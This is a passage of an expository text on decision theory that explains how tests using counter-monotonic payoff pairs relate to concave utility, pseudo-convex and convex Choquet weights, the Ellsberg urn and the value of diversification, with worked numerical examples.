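If V has to be additive only for comonotonic pairs, many rules qualify, including one that values each payoff at its worst outcome. Two comonotonic payoffs reach their lowest amounts in the same state, so the worst outcome of their sum is the sum of their worst outcomes. But this rule values the heads bet and the tails bet at 0 each and both together at 100.

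*Integral representation without additivity* (Schmeidler, 1986) identifies all the continuous rules of this kind. Each rule gives every event a weight, equal to the value of receiving 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and the weights of separate events need not add up as probabilities do. The value of a payoff is its worst amount plus each increase to the next possible amount, multiplied by the weight of the event that the payoff is at least that amount. The worst-outcome rule is the case in which every event that is not certain has a weight of 0.

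The cautious person who values the heads bet and the tails bet at 40 each could be using such a rule, with a weight of 0.4 on each outcome. The person then values a bet that pays more on heads as if heads had probability 0.4 and tails 0.6, and a bet that pays more on tails as if the probabilities were reversed. Comonotonic payoffs and their sum rank the states in the same order, so the person can value them all with the same probabilities. The heads bet and the tails bet rank the states in opposite orders, so the person values them with different probabilities. The person would be neutral about combining these two bets only if the weights of heads and tails added up to 1, which would make the two sets of probabilities the same.

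The difference matters in risk management, where the diversification benefit that a risk measure ρ assigns to a portfolio of losses X and Y is ρ(X) + ρ(Y) − ρ(X + Y). Distortion riskmetrics are the measures that assign no benefit to comonotonic losses, depend only on the distribution of losses and satisfy a continuity condition. They include the regulatory measures used for banks, according to *Counter-monotonic risk allocations and distortion risk measures* (2024). A regulator who gave no benefit to counter-monotonic losses, which hedge each other as well as their distributions allow, would have to use the expected loss.

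### Independence, bookmaking and arbitrage

Principi and colleagues came to the subject through an axiom called independence. If X and Y are equally valued, the axiom requires an equal mix of X and any third payoff C to be as good as an equal mix of Y and C, and likewise for other proportions. In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann used it to derive subjective expected utility, which is expected utility calculated with the person's own probabilities. *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (Schmeidler 1989) applies the axiom only to comonotonic payoffs and derives a theory in which the weights on events need not add up as probabilities do.

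Principi and colleagues first guessed that applying the axiom only to counter-monotonic payoffs would give another route to the same theory. Instead, they recovered subjective expected utility in full. The cautious person with weights of 0.4, who values the heads bet and 40 in cash equally, shows why.

- Let C be a second copy of the heads bet. Half the heads bet with half of C is worth 40. Half the cash with half of C pays 70 on heads and 20 on tails, and is worth 0.4·70 + 0.6·20 = 40. The axiom holds.
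- Let C be the tails bet. Half the heads bet with half of C pays 50 for certain. Half the cash with half of C pays 20 on heads and 70 on tails, and is worth 40. The axiom fails.

The same approach works for Bruno de Finetti's 1931 bookmaking argument, which holds that a rational person should never accept a set of bets that together lead to a sure loss. If the cautious person will buy or sell either bet for 40, a bookmaker can buy both for 80 and collect 100 whatever happens. De Finetti concluded that a rational person values payoffs at their expected value under some probabilities. Principi and colleagues show that this conclusion follows from assuming additivity only for counter-monotonic payoffs.

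That leaves de Finetti with less to defend, but the main objection remains. A cautious person could sell one bet for 40 and then demand 60 for the other, because the two together are worth 100. Principi and colleagues themselves describe additivity as natural in finance but highly restrictive for individual choice.

It is much easier to accept in a financial market that the values of perfectly offsetting bets add up. If two bets that together always pay 100 traded at 40 each, anyone could buy both and make a sure profit of 20. The fundamental theorem of asset pricing holds that a market without such opportunities prices every asset at its expected value under some probabilities, which need not match anyone's beliefs. Here too, prices take this form if they add up for counter-monotonic assets, if an asset that never pays less than another never costs less, and if a sure payment of 1 costs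 1.

Principi and colleagues conjecture that several of their results need only an even smaller set of pairs, those in which every state has at least one payoff at its lowest amount, or every state has at least one at its highest. Bets on disjoint events qualify. The pair that pays 0, 50 and 100 against 90, 10 and 0 is counter-monotonic but does not qualify, because both payoffs are intermediate in the middle state.

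### Expected utility: acceptance forces concave utility

A person with a preference for diversification never considers a blend of equally valued risks worse than the risks themselves, and may consider it better. Under expected utility, counter-monotonic pairs are enough to test this condition too.

Take an event A with probability ½, and let X pay x if A happens and y if not. Let Y be the mirror image of X. Both have expected utility ½u(x) + ½u(y), so they are equally valued whatever the utility function u is. Half of each pays (x + y)/2 for certain. A person who finds this blend at least as good as X therefore has

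u((x + y)/2) ≥ ½u(x) + ½u(y).

If the person accepts the blend for every x and y, the inequality holds for every x and y, and u is midpoint concave. For a continuous u, this implies concavity. For example, the point ¾x + ¼y is halfway between x and (x + y)/2, so using the inequality twice gives

u(¾x + ¼y) ≥ ½u(x) + ½u((x + y)/2) ≥ ¾u(x) + ¼u(y).

Further halving gives the inequality for eighths, sixteenths and so on, and continuity fills in the remaining proportions.

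Suppose x is 64 and y is 16, so the blend always pays 40. With square-root utility, each bet has an expected utility of ½·8 + ½·4 = 6 and a cash value of 36, so the blend is worth 4 more than either bet. For any x and y, the gain in cash is (√x − √y)²/4, which is never negative. With squared utility, each bet has an expected utility of ½·4,096 + ½·256 = 2,176, and the blend has 1,600. The loss in utility is always (x − y)²/4, so someone with squared utility refuses the blend whenever x and y differ.

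A person who accepts one blend may refuse another at different amounts. Suppose utility rises by 2 per unit of money up to 50, by 1 per unit from 50 to 100, and by 3 per unit after that. With x = 0 and y = 100, the blend has a utility of 100 and each bet has an expected utility of 75, so the person accepts the blend. With x = 50 and y = 150, the blend has a utility of 150 and each bet has an expected utility of 200, so the person refuses it. A test can therefore find a violation with one pair, but establishing concavity requires covering the whole range of amounts.

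### Events that are not even-chance

If A does not have probability ½, X and its mirror image are usually not equally valued, but Principi and colleagues prove that the conclusion still holds. If a person maximizes expected utility, u is continuous, and some event has a probability strictly between 0 and 1, then three statements are equivalent: the person accepts every blend of equally valued payoffs, the person accepts every blend of equally valued counter-monotonic payoffs, and u is concave.

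Concave utility makes every such blend acceptable, because in each state the utility of the blended amount is at least the weighted average of the two utilities. It is harder to show the converse, that accepting counter-monotonic blends implies concave utility. Principi and colleagues' method is easiest to follow when A has probability 0.6 and u is increasing. Suppose that u is not concave. Then for some amounts m < M, the graph of u between m and M lies strictly below the straight line joining its endpoints. Rescale u so that u(m) = 0 and u(M) = 3, and let a and b be the amounts with u(a) = 1 and u(b) = 2.

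The bets "b if A, m if not" and "m if A, M if not" are counter-monotonic and equally valued, with expected utilities of 0.6·2 = 1.2 and 0.4·3 = 1.2. A blend with a share λ of the bet on b, chosen to pay exactly a if A happens, pays λm + (1−λ)M if A does not happen. The utility of that second amount is less than 3(1−λ) because u lies below the line. The person accepts the blend only if its expected utility, 0.6·1 + 0.4·u(λm + (1−λ)M), is at least 1.2, so u(λm + (1−λ)M) must be at least 1.5. This requires λ < ½, so a must be closer to m than to b.

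The bets "M if A, m if not" and "a if A, M if not" are also counter-monotonic, and both have an expected utility of 1.8. As before, the blend that pays b if A happens shows that b is closer to a than to M. So the steps from m to a, a to b and b to M get longer, and the first covers less than a third of the distance from m to M. But at a, utility has already risen by a third of its total rise, so u lies above the line there. That contradicts the assumption, so u must be concave. Other probabilities require a different number of steps, but the argument is similar.

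Gérard Debreu and Tjalling Koopmans had already shown in 1982 that accepting every blend is equivalent to concave utility, even without assuming that u is continuous. They proved that if a quasi-concave function is a sum of terms that each depend on a different variable, at most one of the terms can fail to be concave. The expected utility of a bet on a coin toss is the sum of ½u(heads amount) and ½u(tails amount). Both terms use the same u, so either both are concave or neither is, and u must therefore be concave.

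The exception matters if the utility of money depends on the state. Suppose a person values a bet that pays x on heads and y on tails at x² − 1/y, where both amounts are at least 1. This function is quasi-concave. For example, a bet that pays 1 on heads and 4 on tails has a value of 0.75, as does one that pays about 1.32 on heads and 1 on tails. Half of each pays about 1.16 on heads and 2.5 on tails, and has a value of about 0.95. This person accepts every such blend even though utility on heads is convex, because utility on tails is concave enough to make up for it.

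Lara (2026), in *On Debreu-Koopmans Theorem for Additively Decomposed Quasiconvex Functions with Applications*, tries to get around the restriction to one exception. Lara proves that a sum of S-shaped value functions, which are concave for gains and convex for losses as in prospect theory, has a weaker property called star quasiconvexity, and presents this as a link between diversification and prospect theory. But for a sum that rises with every payment, the property means only that moving all the payments part of the way towards their worst possible levels never raises the value, which is true for anyone who prefers more money to less. A person with an S-shaped value function can still refuse counter-monotonic blends. Suppose a loss of z has a value of −√z. An even chance of losing 100 then has a value of −5, but half of this bet and half of its mirror image is a sure loss of 50, with a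 value of about −7.1.

### Testing risk aversion without known probabilities

The usual definitions of risk aversion need probabilities, because they compare a payoff with its expected value or with a mean-preserving spread. For a bet on tomorrow's weather, the relevant probabilities are the person's own beliefs. In *A powerful tool for analyzing concave/convex utility and weighting functions*, Wakker and Yang (2019) point out that Yaari recognized this problem in 1965 and tested blends instead, but did not notice that under expected utility this is equivalent to testing risk aversion in the usual sense.

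Suppose a person is indifferent between receiving 150 if it rains tomorrow and receiving 100 if it stays dry. The experimenter then offers half of each, which pays 75 if it rains and 50 if it stays dry. Three people with different utilities and beliefs could all report this indifference.

| Utility | Believed chance of rain | Cash value of either bet | Cash value of the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.40 | 60 | 60 |
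| √x | 0.45 | 30 | 61 |
| x² | 0.31 | 83 | 59 |

A person's response to the blend reveals their attitude to risk, even if the experimenter doesn't know the chance of rain. Indifference between the two bets isn't enough, because it also depends on the person's beliefs. The person with square-root utility strictly prefers the blend to either bet, the person with squared utility strictly prefers either bet to the blend, and the person with linear utility is indifferent.

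Wakker and Yang also use blends to compare the risk aversion of two people who disagree about probabilities. Under Yaari's 1969 criterion, one person is more risk averse than another if their certainty equivalents are always lower. That doesn't work when the two have different beliefs, since someone may put a low value on a rain bet only because they expect a dry day.

Wakker and Yang replace averages of money with one person's certainty equivalents. Suppose Ann values "x₁ if A, z₁ if not" at y₁ in cash and "x₂ if A, z₂ if not" at y₂. Bob is more risk averse than Ann if, whenever he is indifferent between "x₁ if B, x₂ if not" and "z₁ if B, z₂ if not", he finds "y₁ if B, y₂ if not" at least as good. If Ann is risk neutral, y₁ and y₂ are weighted averages, so Bob is accepting a blend of his two bets. A and B can be different events, and Ann and Bob can disagree about their probabilities. For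 continuous utilities, Wakker and Yang prove that the condition holds exactly when Bob's utility is a concave transformation of Ann's.

### Comonotonic pairs and the limits of expected utility

Under expected utility, comonotonic pairs can also test whether utility is concave. Wakker and Yang prove that if utility is strictly increasing, a person who accepts every blend of equally valued comonotonic payoffs must have concave utility. Tallon and Chateauneuf had proved this earlier for differentiable utility. For example, the gambler with squared utility is indifferent between 100 on heads with 0 on tails and 80 on heads with 60 on tails, since both have an expected utility of 5,000. Half of each pays 90 on heads and 30 on tails, for an expected utility of 4,500. So the gambler refuses this blend too, though blending the heads and tails bets lowers expected utility much more, from 5,000 to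 2,500.

A test that uses only comonotonic pairs needs the assumption that utility is strictly increasing. Wakker and Yang give the example of somebody who assigns utility 1 to every gain, 0 to breaking even and −1 to every loss. Among bets on a fair coin that pay at least as much on heads as on tails, this person likes every blend of equally valued bets at least as much as the bets themselves, although the utility function is not concave. A single counter-monotonic pair is enough to show that it is not. Winning 1 on heads and losing 10 on tails has an expected utility of 0, and so does its mirror image, but half of each is a sure loss of 4.5, with a utility of −1.

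Outside expected utility, tests that use comonotonic pairs can fail to detect risk seeking. A person who follows Yaari's theory and gives an even chance a weight of 0.6 is indifferent between equally valued comonotonic payoffs and any blend of them. But this person values the heads bet and the tails bet at 60 each and refuses to swap either for a blend that pays 50. Such a person can strictly prefer every mean-preserving spread to the original payoff, as He and colleagues show.

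Testing counter-monotonic pairs identifies this person immediately, but it can miss others. Under expected utility, anyone who accepts every counter-monotonic blend accepts all blends. If event weights need not be additive, however, a person can accept every counter-monotonic blend and still refuse other blends.

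## Checking event weights: pseudo-convexity

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described bets on an urn for which many people's choices fit no set of probabilities. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they were choosing by probability, the first choice would mean that they consider red more likely than black. They would then have to consider "red or yellow" more likely than "black or yellow", which contradicts their second choice.

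Event weights, which need not add up as probabilities do, can describe both choices. W gives 0 to an event that cannot happen and 1 to an event that must, and a larger event never gets a smaller weight. These weights fit Ellsberg's urn:

| Event | Red | Black | Yellow | Black or yellow | Red or yellow | Red or black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Black and yellow have a weight of 1/6 each but 2/3 together, because the person knows how many balls are black or yellow in total but not how many are black.

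### Computing a Choquet value

Suppose X pays 120 on yellow, 60 on red and nothing on black. Its Choquet value is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the difference between the weight of getting at least that amount and the weight of getting more.

- 120 counts with W(yellow) = 1/6.
- 60 counts with W(red or yellow) − W(yellow) = 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3.
- 0 counts with 1 − W(red or yellow) = 1/2.

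The value is 120·1/6 + 60·1/3 + 0·1/2 = 40.

Now let Y pay 120 on black, 60 on red and nothing on yellow. By symmetry, Y is also worth 40. Yellow has a weight of 1/6 in X, where it is the best colour, but 1/2 in Y, where it is the worst. X and Y are counter-monotonic, and a mix of half of each pays 60 whatever the colour, so the mix is worth 20 more than either X or Y alone.

In the full theory, Choquet expected utility, a person converts amounts of money into utility before applying the weights. Curved utility would give the person a separate reason to accept or refuse a blend, so utility is linear from here on unless stated otherwise. Principi and colleagues consider linear utility reasonable for moderate stakes.

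### From blending to adding

A Choquet value V is cash-additive, so adding a sure amount to a payoff raises its value by that amount. Multiplying a payoff by a positive number also multiplies its value by the same number. Neither operation changes whether a pair is counter-monotonic. It follows that a person accepts every blend of equally valued counter-monotonic payoffs exactly when

V(X + Y) ≥ V(X) + V(Y)

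for all counter-monotonic X and Y. This inequality is superadditivity.

Suppose first that the person accepts such blends. Since V is cash-additive, it is then concave on counter-monotonic pairs, so a blend of half X and half Y is worth at least ½V(X) + ½V(Y). Doubling the blend gives the inequality.

Conversely, suppose that V is superadditive for counter-monotonic pairs, and that X and Y are counter-monotonic and both worth a. Then λX and (1−λ)Y are also counter-monotonic, so their sum, the blend, is worth at least λa + (1−λ)a = a.

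The inequality also makes testing easier, because X and Y no longer have to be equally valued. If utility is linear, an experimenter can compare the cash value of the sum with the separate cash values of X and Y.

### Two pairs of bets

Let A and B be events that cannot both happen. A bet that pays 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise is worth the event's weight.

The first test pair is a bet on A and a bet on B. Together they pay 1 if A or B happens, so superadditivity requires

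W(A∪B) ≥ W(A) + W(B).

The second test pair is a bet on A∪B and a bet on "not A".

| | A happens | B happens | Neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A∪B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bet on "not A" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both bets | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Reading from left to right, the bet on A∪B never rises and the bet on "not A" never falls, so they are counter-monotonic. Together they pay a sure 1 plus a bet on B, which is worth 1 + W(B). Superadditivity requires 1 + W(B) ≥ W(A∪B) + W(not A). Rearranging both inequalities gives

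W(A) ≤ W(A∪B) − W(B) ≤ 1 − W(not A).

Weights that satisfy this for all disjoint A and B are pseudo-convex.

The middle term is the weight that A adds when it joins B. W(A) is the weight of A alone, and 1 − W(not A) is the weight A adds when it joins everything else. Pseudo-convexity requires the middle term to lie between these two values. In the urn, yellow has a weight of 1/6 alone and adds 1/2 to "red or black". It adds 1/6 to red and 1/2 to black, so it stays within these bounds.

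A payoff that loses 1 if A happens and pays nothing otherwise is worth −1 + W(not A). The upper bound, 1 − W(not A), is therefore the weight the person gives A when A is bad news, while W(A) is the weight when A is good news.

Neither bound implies the other. Suppose there are three states, and an event's weight is 0 if it contains one state, 0.6 if it contains two and 1 if it contains all three. The lower bound holds, but the upper bound fails because adding state 1 to {2} raises the weight by 0.6, while adding it to {2,3} raises it by only 0.4. Bets that pay 100 on {1,2} and on {2,3} are then worth 60 each, but half of each pays 50, 100 and 50 in the three states and is worth only 50.

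### Why bets are enough

The test pairs use only bets with two possible amounts, but they are enough. Aouani, Chateauneuf and Ventura (2021) proved in Theorem 1 of *Propensity for hedging and ambiguity aversion* that if the weights are pseudo-convex, the person accepts every blend of equally valued counter-monotonic payoffs, however many amounts the payoffs can take. Principi and colleagues, who call the result deep and its proof complex, extended it from money to other outcomes, such as lottery tickets, by replacing each outcome with its utility.

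When there are finitely many states, a fairly short argument is enough. We can number the states so that X never falls and Y never rises from one state to the next.

1. Remove moves that cancel. Suppose that X rises by 1 at some state and Y falls by 1 at the same state. Let U be the event that this state or a later one occurs. The two moves leave X + Y unchanged, add W(U) to V(X) and take 1 − W(not U) away from V(Y). By the lower bound, W(U) + W(not U) ≤ 1, so removing both moves cannot reduce V(X) + V(Y). It is therefore enough to check pairs in which X and Y never move at the same state.

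2. Cut the sum into bets. X + Y consists of its lowest amount plus a stack of bets on events of the form "X + Y is at least t". Where the sum rises, some of these bets start to pay and none stops. Where it falls, some stop and none starts. X therefore collects all the starts and Y all the stops, and both V(X) + V(Y) and V(X + Y) add up bet by bet. So it is enough to check sums that are a bet on a single event E.

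3. Check one bet. If E consists of the states from a to b, then X is a bet on "a or later", and Y is a bet on "b or earlier" minus a sure 1. The two events cover all the states and overlap exactly in E. By the upper bound, W(E) is at least W(a or later) + W(b or earlier) − 1, which is V(X) + V(Y). If E is made up of several separate runs of states, this holds for each run, and by the lower bound the weight of E is at least the sum of the weights of its runs.

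### Full diversification and convex weights

The same method shows what it takes to accept every blend of equally valued payoffs, counter-monotonic or not. Let E and F be any two events. A bet on E and a bet on F together pay 2 if both happen and 1 if only one does, so they are worth W(E∪F) + W(E∩F). Accepting all blends therefore requires

W(E∪F) + W(E∩F) ≥ W(E) + W(F)

for all events. Decision theorists call such weights convex, and others call them supermodular, as does *Kantorovich's Mass Transport Problem for Capacities* (2019). Schmeidler proved in 1989 that convex weights are also sufficient when utility is linear. If utility can be curved, the person must have both convex weights and concave utility, as Tallon and Chateauneuf show in *Diversification, Convex Preferences and Non-Empty Core*, the working paper behind their 2002 article.

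Pseudo-convexity requires the same inequality, but only when E and F are disjoint or together cover all the states. These are exactly the cases in which bets on E and F are counter-monotonic, since the bets are counter-monotonic unless both pay in some state and neither pays in another.

With only three states, the two conditions coincide, because two overlapping events must together cover all three states if neither contains the other. So if a person's choices follow Choquet values with linear utility, a person who accepts all counter-monotonic blends in an experiment with Ellsberg's three colours will accept all other blends too.

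With four states, there are 55 pairs of events in which neither event contains the other. Pseudo-convexity covers 43 of them. In each of the other 12, such as {1,2} and {2,3}, the two events share one state and both exclude another.

Suppose an event's weight depends only on how many of the four states it contains, as follows:

| Number of states | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
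| Added by the latest state | – | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The weights are pseudo-convex because what an event adds to any disjoint event is at least what it adds to nothing and at most what it adds to its complement. A single state adds 0 to nothing, 0.4 to one state, 0.1 to two states and 0.5 to the other three. An event of two states adds 0.4 to nothing, 0.5 to one state and 0.6 to the other two, and an event of three states adds 0.5 to nothing and 1 to the remaining state. The weights are not convex, because convexity requires that what an event adds never shrinks as the event it joins grows, and a single state adds less to two states than to one.

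A bet of 100 on any two states is worth 40 to this person. Half a bet on {1,2} combined with half a bet on {3,4} pays 50 for certain, so the person accepts the blend. Half a bet on {1,2} combined with half a bet on {2,3} pays 50, 100, 50 and 0 in states 1 to 4. The first 50, paid in states 1, 2 and 3, has weight 0.5, and the extra 50 in state 2 has weight 0, so this blend is worth 50·0.5 + 50·0 = 25. The person refuses it because it is worth 15 less than either bet.

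If the four states are equally likely, the refused blend is an ordinary case of diversification. The states could be the four results of two coin tosses, with {1,2} as heads on the first toss and {2,3} as heads on the second, so the two bets are independent. The person would gladly combine bets on heads and tails of one coin but would not spread a bet over two coins.

### Sure diversification and the core

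The core of W is the set of all probabilities P with P(A) ≥ W(A) for every event A. Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009), in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, recall Schmeidler's theorem that W is convex exactly when its core is not empty and the Choquet value of every payoff is that payoff's lowest expected value over the core. In Ellsberg's urn, the core consists of the probabilities that give red 1/3 and give black and yellow at least 1/6 each. X pays 120 on yellow, 60 on red and 0 on black, so its expected value is lowest when yellow has the smallest probability the core allows, 1/6. Black then has probability 1/2, and the expected value is 40, as before.

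Convex weights favour every kind of diversification because the worst probabilities for X may not be the worst for Y. When a single set of probabilities has to apply to both payoffs, their combined value is at least the sum of their separate worst-case values.

Some worst-case rules are not Choquet values, as *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016) points out. Suppose a person thinks the probabilities of three states are either 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 or 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and values each bet at the lower of its two expected values. A bet of 100 on states 2 and 3 is then worth 60, and a bet of 100 on state 3 is worth 30. Together they are worth 100 under either set of probabilities, but a Choquet value would have to be 60 + 30 = 90 because the two bets are comonotonic.

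The core also determines whether a person accepts sure diversification, which means that when any number of equally valued payoffs combine into a certain amount, the person likes that amount at least as much as each payoff. Tallon and Chateauneuf show that this preference implies a non-empty core, and that the converse holds if utility is concave. Suppose utility is linear and P is in the core. Then no payoff has a Choquet value above its expected value under P, so if several payoffs are all worth v, each has an expected value of at least v. Any blend of them does too, and a certain blend pays its expected value, so it pays at least v.

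The four-state weights pass this test. If each state has probability 1/4, events of one, two and three states have probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which are at least as high as their weights of 0, 0.4 and 0.5.

If only two payoffs combine into a certain amount, the still weaker condition W(A) + W(not A) ≤ 1 for every event A is enough. Chateauneuf and Ventura connect this condition to trading, quoting an example by Sujoy Mukerji and Jean-Marc Tallon. An asset pays 1 in a low state with weight 0.3 and 3 in a high state with weight 0.4. Owning the asset is worth 1 + 2·0.4 = 1.8. The obligation to pay 1 or 3 later after selling it short is worth −3 + 2·0.3 = −2.4. This person buys at prices below 1.8, sells short at prices above 2.4, and does not trade in between.

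James Dow and Sérgio Werlang had earlier used convex weights to derive a no-trade interval, a range of prices at which an investor neither buys an asset nor sells it short. Chateauneuf and Ventura show that such an interval exists for every asset exactly when utility is concave and the weights of an event and its complement never add up to more than 1. An expected utility maximizer has no such interval.

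With linear utility, the conditions on weights match up with the blends that a person accepts as follows.

| Condition on the weights | Equally valued payoffs whose blends the person accepts |
|---|---|
| W(A) + W(not A) ≤ 1 for every event A | Two payoffs, if the blend is certain |
| Non-empty core | Any number of payoffs, if the blend is certain |
| Pseudo-convex | Two counter-monotonic payoffs |
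| Convex | Any payoffs |

Convexity implies the other three conditions, and each of the others implies the one in the top row. But a non-empty core does not imply pseudo-convexity. For example, the three-state weights of 0, 0.6 and 1 violate the upper bound, but their core contains equal probabilities. A pseudo-convex W can also have an empty core, which a model by Principi and colleagues allows.

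### The double-cautious model

Principi and colleagues introduced the double-cautious model to show that pseudo-convexity allows choices that convexity rules out. It is a Choquet value with two restrictions on the weights:

- If an event has a positive weight, its complement has a weight of 0.
- No event has a weight above 0.5, except the event that contains every state.

Suppose a bet pays 100 if E happens and nothing otherwise. Under the first restriction, if this bet is worth anything, the same bet on "not E" is worthless. Under the second, the bet on E is worth at most 50 unless E is certain. Principi and colleagues also describe the first restriction in terms of hope. A person may hope for a payoff's full value only if getting less has a weight of 0.

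These weights are always pseudo-convex. For disjoint A and B, if A has a positive weight, B has a weight of 0 because it lies in the complement of A, so the lower bound W(A∪B) ≥ W(A) + W(B) holds. It also holds if A has a weight of 0. If A∪B does not cover everything, the upper bound holds because W(A∪B) is at most 0.5 and 1 − W(not A) is at least 0.5. If it does, B is "not A" and the two sides of the upper bound are equal.

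Principi and colleagues' example uses a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Sets of numbers with total length p have weight 0 if p is below 0.5 and √(2p − 1)/2 if p is from 0.5 up to 1. Let X and Y both pay 2 if the number is below 0.5. X also pays 1 if it is between 0.5 and 0.58, Y pays 1 if it is between 0.58 and 0.66, and each pays nothing otherwise. Each is worth 0.2. A half-and-half mix pays 2 if the number is below 0.5 and 0.5 if it is between 0.5 and 0.66, and is worth only about 0.14. Refusing the mix does not conflict with pseudo-convexity, because X and Y both pay the most when the number is below 0.5.

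The model can also produce an empty core. One example has seven states and the seven groups {1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7} and {3,5,6}. Any two groups share exactly one state, and every state belongs to three groups. An event has weight 1 if it contains all seven states, 0.5 if it contains at least one group but not all seven states, and 0 otherwise. These weights are double-cautious because any two groups overlap, so an event and its complement cannot both contain a group.

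A bet of 100 on any group is worth 50. A blend of one seventh of each of the seven bets pays 300/7, or about 43, in every state, because each state belongs to three groups. The person prefers any one of the bets to this sure 43, so sure diversification fails. No pair of counter-monotonic payoffs reveals this failure, so testing pairs is not enough to establish that a person accepts sure blends of many payoffs, unless the experimenter also knows that the weights have a non-empty core.

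The model is extreme as a description of people. Someone who treats heads and tails alike must give both a weight of 0, and so values a coin flip for 100 at nothing. Even an event with a 99 percent chance has a weight of at most 0.5. Principi and colleagues present the model mainly to prove that new models are possible. The one practical advantage they see is that its two restrictions apply to single payoffs and can be checked without blending anything.

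### Does pseudo-convexity describe ambiguity aversion?

Ambiguity is uncertainty about probabilities, such as not knowing how many of the balls are black and how many are yellow, and ambiguity aversion is a dislike of it. Since Schmeidler's work, many theorists have defined ambiguity aversion as accepting every blend, which for Choquet values with linear utility means convex weights. Epstein (1999), in *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion*, doubted that this definition suits ordinary bets on events and proposed another. Two people betting on Ellsberg's urn show why one might doubt it.

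| Weight | Red | Black | Yellow | Black or yellow | Red or yellow | Red or black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bob | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Ann makes both of Ellsberg's choices, preferring a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Yet her weights are not pseudo-convex. She values bets that pay 100 on black and 100 on yellow at 30 each, but she values half of each, which pays 50 if the ball is black or yellow, at only 27.5. Bob's weights are convex, so he accepts every blend of equally valued payoffs. But he makes the opposite of Ellsberg's choices both times, preferring the bet whose odds he does not know.

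Neither of them uses known probabilities as weights. Bob gives red a weight of 0.10, although he knows that its probability is 1/3. He dislikes risk in general, and dislikes it more when the chances are known. Most of his willingness to diversify therefore has nothing to do with ambiguity. *Allais, Ellsberg, and preferences for hedging* (2017) makes the more general point that a preference for hedging doesn't guarantee choices like Ellsberg's if the person violates expected utility when the probabilities are known.

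Suppose a person facing Ellsberg's urn takes known chances at face value, so that red has a weight of 1/3 and "black or yellow" a weight of 2/3, and treats black and yellow alike. The lower bound implies that the weights of black and yellow add up to at most 2/3, so black weighs at most 1/3 and a bet on red is at least as good as a bet on black. The upper bound implies that the weights of "red or black" and "red or yellow" add up to at most 1 + 1/3, so each is at most 2/3 and a bet on "black or yellow" is at least as good as a bet on "red or yellow". Each bound thus accounts for one of Ellsberg's choices, although both also allow indifference.

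Schmeidler's setting makes this assumption. Payoffs are lotteries with known probabilities, and the person ranks them by expected utility, so any departure from expected utility in bets on events must come from ambiguity.

With more than three states, the case for pseudo-convexity is weaker, because it can allow weights that doubt about probabilities can't explain. The person with four states gives any two states a weight of 0.4 and any three a weight of 0.5. Suppose these were the lowest probabilities the person thought possible. Then every pair of states would have a probability of at least 0.4 under every distribution the person considered. States 1, 2 and 3 form three pairs, and each state is in two of them, so the three states together would have a probability of at least 3·0.4/2 = 0.6, which is more than their weight of 0.5. Convex weights never have this problem, since they are the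 lowest probabilities in their core.

But an ambiguity-averse person can have a reason to be less keen on blends that hedge only partly. Berger and Eeckhoudt (2021), in *Risk, ambiguity, and the value of diversification*, return to an example of Daniel Bernoulli's, in which a merchant called Sempronius has to send goods worth 8,000 ducats by sea. He can use one ship or split the goods between two, and each ship sinks with probability p, independently of the other. Let W₀ be his wealth if everything arrives, and let L be the value of the goods. The gain in expected utility from using two ships is

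p(1−p)·[2u(W₀ − L/2) − u(W₀ − L) − u(W₀)].

The expression in brackets is positive if utility is strictly concave. The factor p(1−p) is half the probability that exactly one of the two ships sinks, which is when splitting the goods helps.

Suppose that Sempronius does not know p and asks two experts. One says p is 0.5 and the other says 0.9, so p(1−p) is 0.25 or 0.09. If he trusts them equally and is neutral towards ambiguity, he uses the average, 0.17. If he is so averse to ambiguity that he follows the more pessimistic expert, he uses 0.09, and ambiguity aversion almost halves his gain from the second ship. When a ship is very likely to sink, both ships will probably sink, so there is little to gain from splitting the goods.

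If the experts put the chance of sinking at 0.1 and 0.5, ambiguity aversion has the opposite effect, because the pessimistic expert's factor is 0.25, more than the average of 0.17. Berger and Eeckhoudt prove that ambiguity aversion lowers the value of diversification if both experts think a ship has at least a 50% chance of sinking. They find similar results in a second model, in which the decision maker averages over the experts but gives extra weight to bad news.

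In all these cases the second ship still has positive value to a risk-averse merchant. So Berger and Eeckhoudt's result concerns how much diversification is worth, while convexity and pseudo-convexity concern only whether a person accepts it. Berger and Eeckhoudt also report Mukerji and Tallon's argument that ambiguity-averse people may not want to diversify at all, because diversifying exposes them to too many sources of ambiguity.

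The result depends on the ships being independent. Suppose pirates are waiting on one of two routes, so that exactly one of two ships will be lost. One expert thinks the pirates are on the northern route with probability 3/4, and the other thinks the probability is 1/4. A merchant with linear utility who gives the experts equal weight values the goods at 4,000 ducats on either route and gains nothing by splitting them. A merchant who judges each plan by the more pessimistic expert's probability values the goods at 2,000 on either route. Sending half by each route delivers 4,000 for certain, and ambiguity aversion does not change the value of a certain amount, so this merchant gains 2,000 by splitting.

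## Checking a probability weighting function: dual subadditivity

When a person knows the probabilities, as with dice or a lottery, an event's weight can depend on its probability alone. A probability weighting function g gives an event A the weight W(A) = g(P(A)), where g is nondecreasing, g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. Choquet values with these weights and linear utility are the values in Yaari's dual theory. For example, let g(p) = p², and let X pay 100 with probability 0.2, 40 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. X pays at least 40 with probability 0.5 and a further 60 with probability 0.2, so it is worth 40·0.5² + 60·0.2² = 12.4.

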